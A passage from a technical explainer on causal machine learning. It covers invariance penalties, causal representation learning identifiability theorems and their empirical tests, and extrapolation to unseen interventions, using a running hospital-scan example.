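where R is the mean squared error and the weights ωᵉ add up to 1. With γ = 0 only the reference counts, and γ = 1 gives ordinary training on the weighted data. A very large γ rules out almost any increase in error over the reference.

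L(b) is exactly the largest mean squared error that the rule can have when the mean square of the shift is at most γ times its average in training. This is because the error of a linear rule is a weighted sum of noise and shift, so if the two are independent, the mean squared error is a fixed part from the noise plus a part proportional to the mean square of the shift.

Let Y be the severity of a disease, with variance 1. A texture reading T equals Y plus noise of variance 1, and a marker reading M equals Y plus noise of variance 0.25 plus a shift that depends on the hospital. In training, the mean square of the shift is 0.75. The last four columns of the table give the rule's mean squared error for shifts of different mean squares.

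| γ | Weight on T | Weight on M | No shift | 0.75 | 3.75 | 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 33.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 8.58 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With γ = 5, the rule does better than the fully invariant one for shifts up to five times as strong as those in training, but worse if the shift is 100 times as strong. The developers can't use the training data to choose γ, because the right choice depends on how much future hospitals will differ.

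*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) extended this guarantee to nonlinear data. Its method, CIRRL, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and reconstructs the record from them, and then applies DRIG to these numbers. The autoencoder only has to recover the true latent variables up to an invertible linear mixing and a constant, because a linear rule can undo any such mixing.

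A theorem shows that no other square-integrable function of the data has a lower worst-case error than this predictor over the chosen set of shifts. The theorem requires that the latent variables and Y follow a linear causal model, that environments differ only by added shifts, and that the noise and the shifts have elliptical distributions, such as the normal distribution. The average effect of the shift on Y must also pass through the latent variables. The autoencoder must have recovered those variables, which requires further assumptions about how they produce the data.

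Sola and colleagues tested CIRRL on data from human cells, predicting the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training set contained 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten environments in which researchers had disturbed one of the ten genes. In the test environments, they had disturbed other genes. CIRRL generally had lower errors than IRM and ordinary training, especially for larger γ, though the benefit levelled off above γ = 10. In simulations, IRM did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the simulated shifts were limited in size and IRM is designed to protect against unlimited ones. CIRRL also worked well in simulations where the test data did not have an elliptical distribution.

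### Which invariance to enforce

IRM assumes that the probability of Y given the representation is the same in every environment. This assumption fails at Hospital C even when the representation is T, because only 10% of patients there are sick.

| Quantity | A | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(T = 1 given Y = 1) | 80% | 80% |
| P(Y = 1 given T = 1) | 80% | 31% |
| P(T = 1) | 50% | 26% |

If the developers trained on A and C, IRM would penalise T, although the lung mechanism is the same in both. Domain-adversarial training would also discourage T, because it pushes the values in the third row towards equality. A method that compared the representation separately for sick and healthy patients would keep T.

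Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn from the data which of these conditions to enforce. Each condition corresponds to a different causal structure:

- If the label causes the features, the representation should be independent of the environment given the label.
- If the features cause the label and a hidden factor affects the features, the label should be independent of the environment given the representation.
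- If a hidden factor affects the label and some of its effects, the representation should be independent of the environment.

SaCRL measures how strongly the current representation violates each condition. It then minimises the prediction loss in the worst environments plus λ times a smooth approximation of the smallest violation. All three conditions influence the network early in training, but the one with the smallest violation increasingly dominates. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the correct condition without losing accuracy, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one.

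Behnam and Wang prove that the method picks the correct structure with probability at least

1 − 6 exp(−nη² / (2048κ⁴)),

where n is the number of records per environment, κ is a constant of the dependence measure and η is the smallest violation that any accurate representation must have under a wrong condition. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, a 95% guarantee takes almost a million records per environment. Nobody knows η in advance.

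The theorem also requires faithful data, environments that differ in enough ways to test all three conditions, and training that reaches the optimum. One of the three structures must be correct, and in the proof the environment acts only through a hidden factor. The hospital example violates this last assumption because a hospital's routine changes the mechanism of M directly.

In simulations, the method needed far less data than the bound suggests. It chose the correct structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 records in total. On five tests built from published causal graphs, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

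The results on real images are harder to interpret. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. SaCRL selected the second structure when Behnam and Wang left out photographs or cartoons, and the first when they left out paintings or sketches. Statistical tests rejected all three conditions in every case. Behnam and Wang therefore describe the selected structure as the closest one available, not as a discovery about how the images arose.

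They also used Colored MNIST, a set of digit images that closely matches the hospital example. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, and the colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training set, 80% in the other, and only 10% of the test images. SaCRL classified 45.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training, 24.3% for V-REx and 21.3% for IRM. All four results are worse than guessing, so SaCRL reduced the network's reliance on colour but did not remove it.

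Behnam and Wang's explanation for IRM's low score, that IRM enforces the wrong condition, is doubtful. The two labels are about equally common in every environment, so the shape of the digit satisfies IRM's condition just as T does in A and D. IRM also scored six points below ordinary training, a small gap compared with the standard deviations across the five runs (11 points for ordinary training and 13 for IRM).

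### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz created DomainBed in 2021 to compare such methods on equal terms. Researchers train on all but one of a dataset's domains, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each domain. The original comparison found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods.

Settings such as λ are very hard to choose. If the developers choose λ by accuracy on new patients from A and D, they will pick λ = 0, because M predicts better there. If they choose it by accuracy in B, a large λ will work, but they will have used labelled data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this second approach *oracle selection*.

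Behnam and Wang ran their comparison on three DomainBed datasets: PACS; VLCS, which combines four photo collections; and OfficeHome, which contains images of 65 kinds of object in four styles. They used oracle selection to choose the weight of the invariance penalty. The table gives the average accuracy on the domain left out of training.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
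| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 74.3% | 56.5% |
| IRM | 62.2% | 74.5% | 56.1% |
| V-REx | 62.0% | 73.6% | 55.9% |
| SaCRL | 64.3% | 78.7% | 59.6% |

IRM and V-REx were within a point of ordinary training on all three datasets, so the 2021 finding still held for them in 2026. SaCRL's lead of two to four points is hard to judge, partly because ordinary training has no penalty weight that could benefit from oracle selection. The researchers also kept the large pretrained network fixed and trained only a few layers on top of it. When they trained the whole network, with PACS photographs as the unseen domain, SaCRL reached 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. This test left little room for improvement because photographs resemble the images used for pretraining, and the researchers did not repeat it with sketches or cartoons.

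A change from photographs to sketches, like the distortions in LAION-C, removes familiar cues but rarely reverses their correlation with the label. Invariance penalties can help most when a strong shortcut's correlation with the label reverses and already varies across the training environments. If the cues are merely missing, a network needs other features that still work in the new style, and penalizing unstable features does not provide them.

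## Recovering causal variables from raw data

Invariance penalties act on a network's predictions and leave open what the numbers inside the network stand for. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover the quantities behind the scans themselves. It assumes that *latent variables* Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ), which nobody has recorded, follow a structural causal model with its own graph. An unknown *mixing function* g turns them into the recorded data:

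X = g(Z).

For the scans, Z could contain the severity of the disease, the coarseness of the lung texture and the brightness of the scanner marker. Researchers look for the graph over Z and an encoder h that undoes g. With both, they could apply transport formulas to scans.

### Why one dataset is not enough

Suppose Z₁ (texture) and Z₂ (marker) are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

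W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

W₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2

W₁ and W₂ are also independent and standard normal. A second mixing function, which rotates W back to Z and then applies g, produces exactly the same scans. An encoder that returns W therefore fits the data as well as one that returns Z, however many scans there are, even though each entry of W mixes texture and marker equally.

Other distributions have the same problem. Stretching the scale of a continuous variable in the right way makes it normal, so one can stretch both variables, rotate them and undo the stretching. This gives another pair of independent variables with the original distributions.

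*Nonlinear independent component analysis* is the task of recovering independent variables after a nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it has no unique solution without further assumptions. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for *disentanglement*, which means training networks so that separate outputs correspond to separate factors in the data. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues cite both results in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) and point out that these results apply even to the simplest graphs, those without arrows.

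Arrows between the variables add another ambiguity. Suppose Z₂ = Z₁ + U₂, where U₂ is noise independent of Z₁. The scans are then also a function of Z₁ and U₂, so a graph without arrows fits the same data.

### What an intervention adds

In the earlier example of two independent variables, raising the variance of Z₁ from 1 to 4 gives the rotated variables a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 each and a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. This intervention changes only one variance in Z, but in W it changes both variances and introduces a correlation of −0.6, which requires changes to at least two mechanisms. Researchers who know that the intervention affected only one mechanism can therefore rule out W.

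The kind of intervention also matters. In the model Z₂ = Z₁ + U₂, changing only the variance of U₂ changes one mechanism whether the latent variables are Z₁ and Z₂ or Z₁ and U₂, so the graph with no arrow between Z₁ and U₂ still fits. If researchers instead draw Z₂ at random, independently of Z₁, then Z₂ − Z₁, which a rival encoder would output as U₂, becomes correlated with Z₁, and that graph no longer fits. An intervention is *perfect* if it cuts a variable off from all its causes in this way, whether the variable then varies at random or stays constant.

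### A theorem for unknown interventions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that perfect interventions can identify any number of latent variables, even if the mechanisms and the mixing function can take any smooth form. Their theorem has eight assumptions:

1. The latent variables follow a structural causal model with independent noise terms and no cycles, and researchers know how many variables there are.
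2. The latent variables are faithful to the graph, so no causal paths cancel exactly.
3. The mixing function is smooth, and so is the function that undoes it. Different latent values therefore never give the same scan, and there is no measurement noise.
4. All environments share the mixing function and every mechanism on which nobody intervenes.
5. Each environment has a perfect intervention on exactly one variable.
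6. Each variable has at least one pair of environments with two different interventions on it. Researchers know which environments form a pair, but not which variable the pair belongs to.
7. All densities are smooth, and every combination of real values has positive density.
8. The ratio of the two densities that a pair of interventions gives its variable has a slope that is never zero. Normal distributions with equal variances and different means satisfy this. A change of variance, as in the example above, fails at the single value z = 0, which Varıcı and colleagues' version of the condition permits.

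If an encoder and graph satisfy these assumptions and reproduce the data in every environment, they must match the true ones, except that the variables may have different labels and each may be on a different scale.

The proof relies on a cancellation. Take the two environments that intervene on Z₁. Their scan densities p and p′ contain the same factors for all other variables and the same correction for the mixing function, so dividing one by the other leaves

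p(x) / p′(x) = q(z₁) / q′(z₁),

where q and q′ are the two densities of Z₁. This ratio depends on z₁ alone. For a rival encoder, the same ratio must depend on just one of its outputs, say the third. By assumption 8, both expressions rise or fall throughout, so each value of the ratio corresponds to one value of z₁ and one value of the third output. The third output is therefore Z₁ on a different scale. The same argument works for every other variable.

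For example, suppose the two interventions draw Z₁ from normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and 0. The ratio is then exp(z₁ − ½). If developers trained a classifier to tell the two environments apart, using equal numbers of scans from each, the best possible classifier would give log-odds of z₁ − ½. They could then compute Z₁ from the scans without labels for it.

Faithfulness then determines the graph. Suppose the true graph has an arrow Z₁ → Z₂ that the rival graph lacks. In the environments with interventions on Z₁, the two variables are independent under the rival graph, given the causes of Z₂ in that graph. Rescaling doesn't affect independence, so the true variables would be independent too, which faithfulness rules out.

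More interventional data cannot remove the ambiguity in labels and scales. If one encoder returns the coarseness of the texture and another returns its logarithm, any intervention on the first has a counterpart on the second that produces the same scans. Somebody still has to look at examples to find out which output is the texture, and the units remain arbitrary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do, however, measure the strength of an arrow in a way that does not depend on scale. They cut the arrow, feed the effect an independent copy of the cause, and calculate how much the joint distribution changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If Z₂ = aZ₁ + noise, and Z₁ and the noise are normal with variance 1, the strength is ½ ln(1 + a²), whatever scales the encoder uses.

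These assumptions are very hard to meet with hospital data. Disease, texture and marker are three latent variables, so the theorem requires six datasets. Two could come from hospitals that randomly assign patients to scanners, each in a different way. Two more would require lung texture that is unrelated to the disease, and the last two would require assigning the disease to patients at random. Hospitals A, B and D differ only in how the marker depends on the disease, and none has a perfect intervention. Yes-or-no variables also violate assumption 7.

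With only two latent variables, an ordinary dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover them. The theorem for this case also requires that the ordinary and changed mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other, because such tuning could let a solution fit while assigning the interventions to the wrong variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested recovery on 50 simulated systems with two-dimensional data. The model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fitted held-out data best, and no other model recovered the variables reliably.

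Assumption 6 is stronger than it seems. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that for interventions on single variables, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to labels. Varıcı and colleagues don't need to know which environments share a target, and they don't have to assume faithfulness. However, they also need data collected without interventions, and each intervention must change its target's mechanism sufficiently. Their algorithm tries different pairings of the environments until one fits. There are 120 possible pairings for five variables and 40,320 for eight.

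### Paired views, videos and general environments

Sometimes researchers have two records of the same case. If a patient is scanned on two machines on the same day, the lungs are the same in both scans but the marker differs. A 2024 method by Yao and colleagues uses such records, called *views*, which can also come from different kinds of sensor. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, explain that the method's theory guarantees recovery of the variables that the views share, but only as a block. The outputs may mix the shared variables in any invertible way, but they contain nothing else.

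Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) object in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that paired data are hard to obtain because collecting them requires direct control over the latent variables. This is less of a problem when two sensors record the same event.

Videos provide further information because each frame follows from earlier ones. CITRIS, a 2022 method, assumes that the latent variables affect each other only from one time step to the next. It also requires a record of which variable somebody intervened on at each step. Li and colleagues explain why effects within a single frame are a problem. In a video of a moving person, the position of one joint limits the position of another at the same instant. A network can predict the next frame well from a blend of the two positions, so training it to predict accurately doesn't ensure that it separates them.

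Most real differences between hospitals affect more than one variable and are not perfect interventions. Jin and Syrgkanis allow environments to differ in any number of mechanisms, but assume a linear causal model and a linear mixing function. They also assume that at most one noise term is normally distributed and that no two have the same distribution. If the strengths of the arrows vary enough across environments, the graph can be recovered exactly from as many environments as there are latent variables.

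The variables themselves can remain mixed with some of their causes. Suppose Z₂ = aZ₁ + noise, with a different value of a in each hospital. Then

Z₂ + 5Z₁ = (a + 5)Z₁ + noise,

which has the same form. Unless Z₂ has an effect that Z₁ doesn't also cause directly, the data fit Z₂ + 5Z₁ as well as Z₂. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is essentially unavoidable without perfect interventions. In the hospital graph, Y → T and Y → M, neither texture nor marker has any effects. The method could therefore recover the disease but return the texture plus any multiple of the disease, and likewise for the marker.

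Ng and colleagues extend this to nonlinear mixing, for latent variables that equal a function of their causes plus normal noise. They recover the full graph but leave the same ambiguity in the variables. Their proof needs many environments, because a long list of derivatives of the log density must vary independently. For a continuous version of the hospital graph, the list has 11 entries, so the theorem requires 12 environments.

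All of these theorems that recover the full graph require that the mechanism of every variable with a cause changes in some environment. This includes the mechanism of the lung texture, which is useful for prediction in the example precisely because it stays the same in every hospital.

### From identifiability to estimates

The theorems assume that researchers know the exact distribution of the data in each environment. With a finite number of scans, researchers can only estimate these distributions. Lee and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that even basic properties of these methods, such as consistency, are poorly understood, including in linear models.

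One result covers a linear causal model with linear mixing, X = BZ, where X contains the p recorded quantities, Z contains the d latent variables, and B is an unknown p × d matrix. An intervention holds one or more latent variables constant, and researchers don't need to know which ones. For every two latent variables, there must be an environment that holds the first constant while the second varies, and another that does the reverse.

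With three latent variables, one environment might hold Z₁ constant, another Z₂ and another Z₃. The data lie in the plane spanned by the second and third columns of B when Z₁ is constant, and in the plane spanned by the first and third when Z₂ is constant. These two planes meet in a line whose direction is the third column, and the other pairs of planes give the other columns. The dimensions of such intersections also show which variables each intervention held constant. The method then finds the arrows by comparing two datasets without interventions in which the noise terms have different variances.

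Holding several variables constant at once greatly reduces the number of environments needed. Each variable has a set of environments in which it is constant, and the method works as long as no variable's set contains another's. Thirteen interventional environments can therefore distinguish up to 1,716 variables. In general, the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, d, whereas it grows at least in proportion to d when each intervention targets only one variable.

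For a total of n records, and if the matrices involved are well behaved, the average error in a column of B is at most a constant times

√( r log(pn) / n ),

where r is the largest number of latent variables that vary at once. The method finds the exact graph with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn), provided that every arrow is stronger than a constant times √(d² log(pn)/n). Doubling the number of latent variables therefore requires about four times as many records. The condition concerns the strength of each arrow, not the correlation it produces, so nearly cancelling paths like those in the drug example are not an obstacle.

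Lee and colleagues know of only one earlier error bound for this problem, published in 2024. It is of order n^(−1/4) and applies to interventions on single variables, so it needs at least on the order of d environments. Halving the error takes 16 times as many records under that bound and about four times as many under the new one.

Both results assume linear mixing without measurement noise, which makes them unsuitable for ordinary images. Under linear mixing, the scan of a patient halfway between two positions would be the average of the scans at those positions, but that average shows two overlapping patients instead of one in the middle. Random noise in every pixel would also move the data off the planes that the method intersects. Lee and colleagues consider their assumptions relevant to experiments that disturb several genes in a cell at once.

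For nonlinear mixing, Varıcı and colleagues give an algorithm with a proof, but it requires exact *scores*, the slopes of the log density. When two environments have interventions on the same variable, their latent scores differ in only one coordinate, so the algorithm looks for the encoder that makes the scores differ in as few coordinates as possible.

Varıcı and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated systems with five latent variables and five recorded ones. They gave the algorithm the correct pairing of environments and an encoder of the right mathematical form. With exact scores, the relative error in the latent variables was 0.03, and the graph had 0.12 wrong arrows on average. With scores estimated from data, these figures rose to 1.19 and 5.1. This is no better than returning zero for every latent variable, which would give an error of 1, and an empty graph, which would give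 about five wrong arrows because the true graphs had five on average. They used only 100 samples per graph, so larger samples might give better results.

### A test in a light tunnel

Researchers usually test a new method on simulated data that satisfy its assumptions. Gamella and colleagues instead used a real device, a light tunnel, whose latent variables they could set. The tunnel is a long chamber with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera behind the filters and several light sensors. Its five latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, θ₁ and θ₂.

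The physics is simple. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, and reflections near the edge of the picture reveal each angle separately. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five inputs from the images, so the necessary information was there. (After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, the researchers corrected their paper to clarify that different inputs do produce different images.)

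Researchers chose one method from each of three families and generated inputs that satisfied each method's assumptions about the latent variables. They then repeated each test with a simulator that produced similar images without noise.

The first method, by Buchholz and colleagues, uses contrastive learning on data from different environments. It assumes a linear causal model with normal noise, a smooth, invertible mixing function and an intervention on each latent variable. Gamella and colleagues gave it 10,000 images from each of six environments. The table shows its results and those of CITRIS.

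| Method and measure | Ideal | Real images | Simulated images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive: correlation with true inputs | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² with the matching input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² with a different input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where its 7.6 errors were no better than guessing. Five variables form ten pairs, and choosing at random for each pair between no arrow and an arrow in either direction would give about 6.7 errors, if a reversed arrow counts as one error. The two sets of images differ mainly in noise, which comes from the flickering lamp and the camera. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing, possibly because noise makes it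 harder to detect the interventions.

CITRIS failed even without noise. The researchers left out a step that the original paper used to choose among trained models, because it required the true latent values, which practitioners would not have. Omitting it may have lowered the scores, but it makes the test more realistic.

The multiview method had one partial success. It recovered the three colours from images paired with readings of the lamp's current and nearby light sensors, even though these readings violated one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles from images paired with angle sensors, although the sensors recorded the angles almost directly. Only the part of the network that processed the sensor readings had learned the angles, not the part that processed the images. Results on simulated images were similar.

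A single method can't represent a whole family, and the researchers favoured methods with public code. They first reproduced the original papers' experiments on synthetic data and searched widely for good settings, but they can't rule out that a different network or more data would have made CITRIS or the multiview method work. The test can't show whether real latent variables follow the assumed causal models, because a computer generated the inputs. But a method meant for real images in general should at least work on a setup as simple as a lamp and two filters.

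### More variables, fewer correct matches

CausalVerse is a synthetic benchmark from 2025 with 200,000 images and 3 million video frames whose latent variables are all known. The ball-on-a-slope comparison of training objectives came from this benchmark. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on robot videos with 57 latent variables. Every version used the same causal constraint, which pulled the latent variables towards a distribution predicted from earlier frames.

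| Training objective | Average correlation | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive learning | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Reconstructing each frame | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Predicting the next frame | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Filling in masked parts | 0.08 | 0.72 |

As with the ball images, the representations contained most of the information about the latent variables but did not separate them. These videos are computer-generated, so camera noise can't explain the failure.

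Such results are a reason to aim for groups of variables. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) define the *active block* as all latent variables on which at least one environment intervenes. They prove that an encoder can recover this block up to an invertible mixing of its members. The interventions may be soft and unpaired, and each may affect several variables at once. But the block must include every cause of its members, and the interventions together must change the scores in as many independent directions as the block has variables. The theorem also assumes independent samples and a known number of latent variables.

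If hospitals differ in how they use their scanners and how common the disease is, the active block contains the marker and its only cause, the disease, as the theorem requires. Some of the encoder's outputs would then depend only on these two variables. But the developers want the texture, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining outputs contain the texture alone. Acartürk and colleagues discuss a 2025 framework by another group that instead recovers blocks that stay the same in all environments. This would suit the hospitals better if they differed only in how they use their scanners, since disease and texture would then form such a block.

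Acartürk and colleagues tested their method on computer-generated images of a robot arm from two viewpoints. In one experiment, all the strict assumptions held, including paired perfect interventions on each of the six joints. The method recovered the joint angles with typical errors between 7 and 27 degrees. RoboPEPP, which trains with labels, had errors between 7 and 22 degrees with labels for 5% of the dataset (about 6,500 poses), and between 2 and 6 degrees with all the labels. Acartürk and colleagues' method used no labels in training, but they needed 1,000 known poses to put its outputs on the right scale.

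The other experiment used videos and violated the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Consecutive frames were similar, other joints moved along with the target joint, and the encoder had more outputs than there were latent variables. With 32 outputs, those designated for the active block explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles when training included the penalty that enforces the block structure, and 23% when it didn't. However, the penalty reduced the share explained by all 32 outputs from 77% to 67%. The experiment shows that the penalty can concentrate information in chosen outputs under realistic complications, but it doesn't test whether the outputs separate one joint from another.

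### What defenders can reply

These failures don't contradict the theorems, which concern what researchers could recover with unlimited data and perfect training. The contrastive method did recover the inputs reasonably well once the noise was gone. Gamella and colleagues consider the theory quite advanced in many respects and call for more effort on implementing it robustly.

There is also evidence that better engineering would help. On the CausalVerse videos, replacing reconstruction with contrastive learning raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.36 without changing the causal constraint. The robot-arm experiments suggest that methods can still recover some useful structure when their assumptions fail. A method that needs no labels for the latent variables can also be worth using even if it performs worse than one trained on thousands of labels.

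This reply is fair as a defence of the research programme, but gives little support for relying on current methods. In the light tunnel, the researchers could calculate the correlation of 0.285 because they had set the inputs. A hospital would not know the true values, but it could train the method several times and compare the results. On the real images, this would have revealed a problem, because five runs produced very different graphs. However, agreement between runs does not prove success. On the simulated images, every run produced a graph with exactly two errors.

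The hospital could also ask a radiologist to label the texture in some scans and check the encoder against these labels. With enough labels, though, it could train a network to recognise the texture directly, as RoboPEPP does for joint angles. The case for causal representation learning is stronger in fields such as genetics, where researchers can intervene on many variables in the laboratory but may not know which latent quantities to label.

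## Extrapolating to unseen interventions and combinations

Even with a perfect encoder, a hospital could not tell what happens under conditions it has never observed. Suppose a trial gave a drug at doses A = 0 and A = 1, and the average symptom scores were 1 and 5. The curves 1 + 4A and 1 + 4A² both fit, but at A = 3 the first gives 13 and the second 37. Adding any multiple of A(A − 1) to either curve produces another that fits, so the data are consistent with any score at A = 3.

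Now suppose the drug affects the score only through a latent variable Z, such as inflammation, and raises Z by 2 per unit of dose. A dose of A = 3 then raises Z by 6. The hospital has to assume this relationship between dose and Z, because recovering Z doesn't establish it. To predict the score, the hospital also has to know how patients with such high values of Z fare. The trial may include a few of them, because Z varies among patients on the same dose.

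### Doses outside the trial

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their model is

Z = MA + V

X = g(Z)

Y = ℓ(Z) + U,

where A is a list of actions, M an unknown matrix, X the scan and Y the outcome. V and U are noise, and U averages zero. V and U may depend on each other, so hidden factors can influence both inflammation and symptoms. But A must be independent of both, as in a randomised trial, and may affect Y only through Z. The average outcome under a new action a is then

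E[Y | do(A = a)] = E[ℓ(Ma + V)].

If M = 2, V is standard normal and ℓ(z) = z², this equals 4a² + 1. The formula matches the observed averages of 1 and 5, and gives 37 at a = 3.

The theorem also requires that V can take any value. Every level of inflammation then has positive density at every dose, so the trial covers the levels of Z needed to answer a question about an unseen dose. In practice, very few patients in the trial may have those levels. At dose 3, half of patients have Z above 6, but at dose 1 only about one in 32,000 does. If the standard deviation of V were 3 instead of 1, 9% of patients at dose 1 would have Z above 6.

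Because of the hidden factors, the hospital can't learn ℓ by regressing Y on Z alone. Saengkyongam and colleagues use *control functions*, a method from econometrics. Regressing Z on A gives M, and the residual is V, up to a constant. For patients with Z = z and V = v, the average outcome is ℓ(z) + λ(v), where λ(v) is the average of U given V = v. Patients with V = 1 have Z = 1 at dose 0 and Z = 3 at dose 1. The hidden factors contribute λ(1) to the average outcome at both doses, so the difference between the averages is ℓ(3) − ℓ(1).

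### Why an affine map is enough

With scans, the hospital observes only X and must learn an encoder φ. The encoder needs to recover Z only up to an *affine* map, meaning an invertible linear map plus a constant. Suppose it returns 5Z − 1. Its average output is then 10A − 1, which is 29 at dose 3. A network that has learned how symptoms depend on this output makes the same prediction at 29 as a network that has learned how they depend on Z makes at Z = 6. With several latent variables, the outputs can mix inflammation with other variables, as long as the mixing is linear.

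An encoder that returns Z³ would fail, because its average output, 8A³ + 6A, isn't linear in A. A line through the values at doses 0 and 1 predicts 42 at dose 3, but the correct value is 234. This kind of extrapolation requires the right scale, even though it doesn't require separating the latent variables. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues separates them but leaves each on an unknown scale, so it isn't enough by itself.

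The assumed linear effect of A also helps to find the right scale. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that an encoder recovers Z up to an affine map exactly when it satisfies two conditions:

- The average of φ(X) is a linear function of A, plus a constant, throughout the training range.
- Different scans that the model can produce have different codes, and the codes cover the whole latent space.

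The first condition rules out Z³ once there is a third dose, because the average at A = ½ is 4, while the line through the averages at the other two doses gives 7. With only two doses, every encoder satisfies this condition, since a line fits any two averages. The theorem therefore requires the training actions to fill an interval, or a region if there are several actions. There must be at least as many actions as latent variables. The mixing function and encoder must be smooth with bounded slopes, and the noise density must be smooth in a strong sense that normal distributions satisfy.

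The noise must also not hide errors in the encoder. Suppose the encoder adds a small wave, sin(3Z), to the correct value. Averaging over standard normal noise shrinks the wave to about 1% of its size but not to zero, so unlimited data would reveal it. Noise spread evenly over exactly one wavelength would erase it, and the theorem rules out any noise distribution that averages some wave to zero. In a finite trial, the shrunken wave may still go unnoticed.

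### From scans to a prediction

The method has five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct the scans, with a penalty when the average code is not a linear function of A. Reconstruction prevents the encoder from returning the same code for every scan.
2. Regress the codes φ(X) on A to obtain a slope W and an intercept α.
3. Calculate each patient's residual, v = φ(X) − (WA + α).
4. Fit the outcome as ν(φ(X)) + ψ(v), the sum of two flexible functions.
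5. For a new action a, average ν(Wa + α + v) over all patients' residuals. Subtract the average of ν(φ(X)) − Y in the trial, which corrects the arbitrary constant in ν.

The researchers choose the largest penalty weight that raises the reconstruction error by less than 20%. Unlike choosing the weight in IRM, this needs no labelled data from the target, though the 20% cutoff is only a rule of thumb.

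Saengkyongam and colleagues tested both stages on simulated data. In the first test, a random neural network turned two or four latent variables into ten recorded ones. With 1,000 observations, the R² between the true latent variables and the best linear function of the codes approached 1 as the actions' effects grew stronger. Autoencoders without the penalty did much worse.

The second test used 10,000 observations and one action, A, drawn uniformly between −γ and γ. The outcome, Y, depended on the latent variable through ℓ(z) = −2z + 10 sin z, which is strongly nonlinear. An ordinary network that predicted Y from A failed outside the training range for γ = 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. The new method improved as the training range widened and was almost exact at γ = 1.2.

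They then trained on actions between −1 and 1 in 2, 4 and 10 dimensions and tested on 100 points with every action between −3 and −1. The method's squared error was far below the ordinary network's and similar to that of a version given the true latent variables. This suggests that using the learned representation instead of the true variables reduced accuracy only slightly.

In two further tests, raising the correlation between V and U from 0 to 0.9 hardly affected the predictions, as the theory implies, and adding moderate noise to X did little harm, even though the theory assumes that X has no noise of its own. These results are encouraging after the contrastive method's failure in the light tunnel, but the simulations had only one latent variable and two recorded ones.

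All the simulations used actions with linear effects on Z. If increasing the dose beyond 2 had no further effect, the shift at dose 3 would be 4 rather than 6, and the average score would be 17 rather than 37, even though the data for doses between 0 and 1 would be identical. If researchers know the shape of the response, they can rescale the dose first, for example by taking its logarithm. The method also fails if doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, because A then depends on the noise.

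As a partial check, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest holding out part of the dose range and comparing the error there with the error on randomly held-out patients. A much larger error on the held-out doses is a warning that the model may extrapolate poorly. But good predictions for doses between 0.8 and 1 can't show whether the drug stops working at a dose of 2.

### Three pictures that fix a fourth

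For new combinations of familiar parts, the useful assumption concerns how latent variables combine. Suppose a picture contains two objects, each absent (0) or present (1), and that f(z₁, z₂) is the brightness of each pixel. If each object adds its own contribution, f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), then

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0).

Three observed combinations therefore determine the fourth.

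Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, extend this to unobserved continuous latent variables. Their decoder, the part of an autoencoder that turns latent variables back into images, sums the outputs of separate networks, one for each block of latent variables, such as the horizontal and vertical position of one ball.

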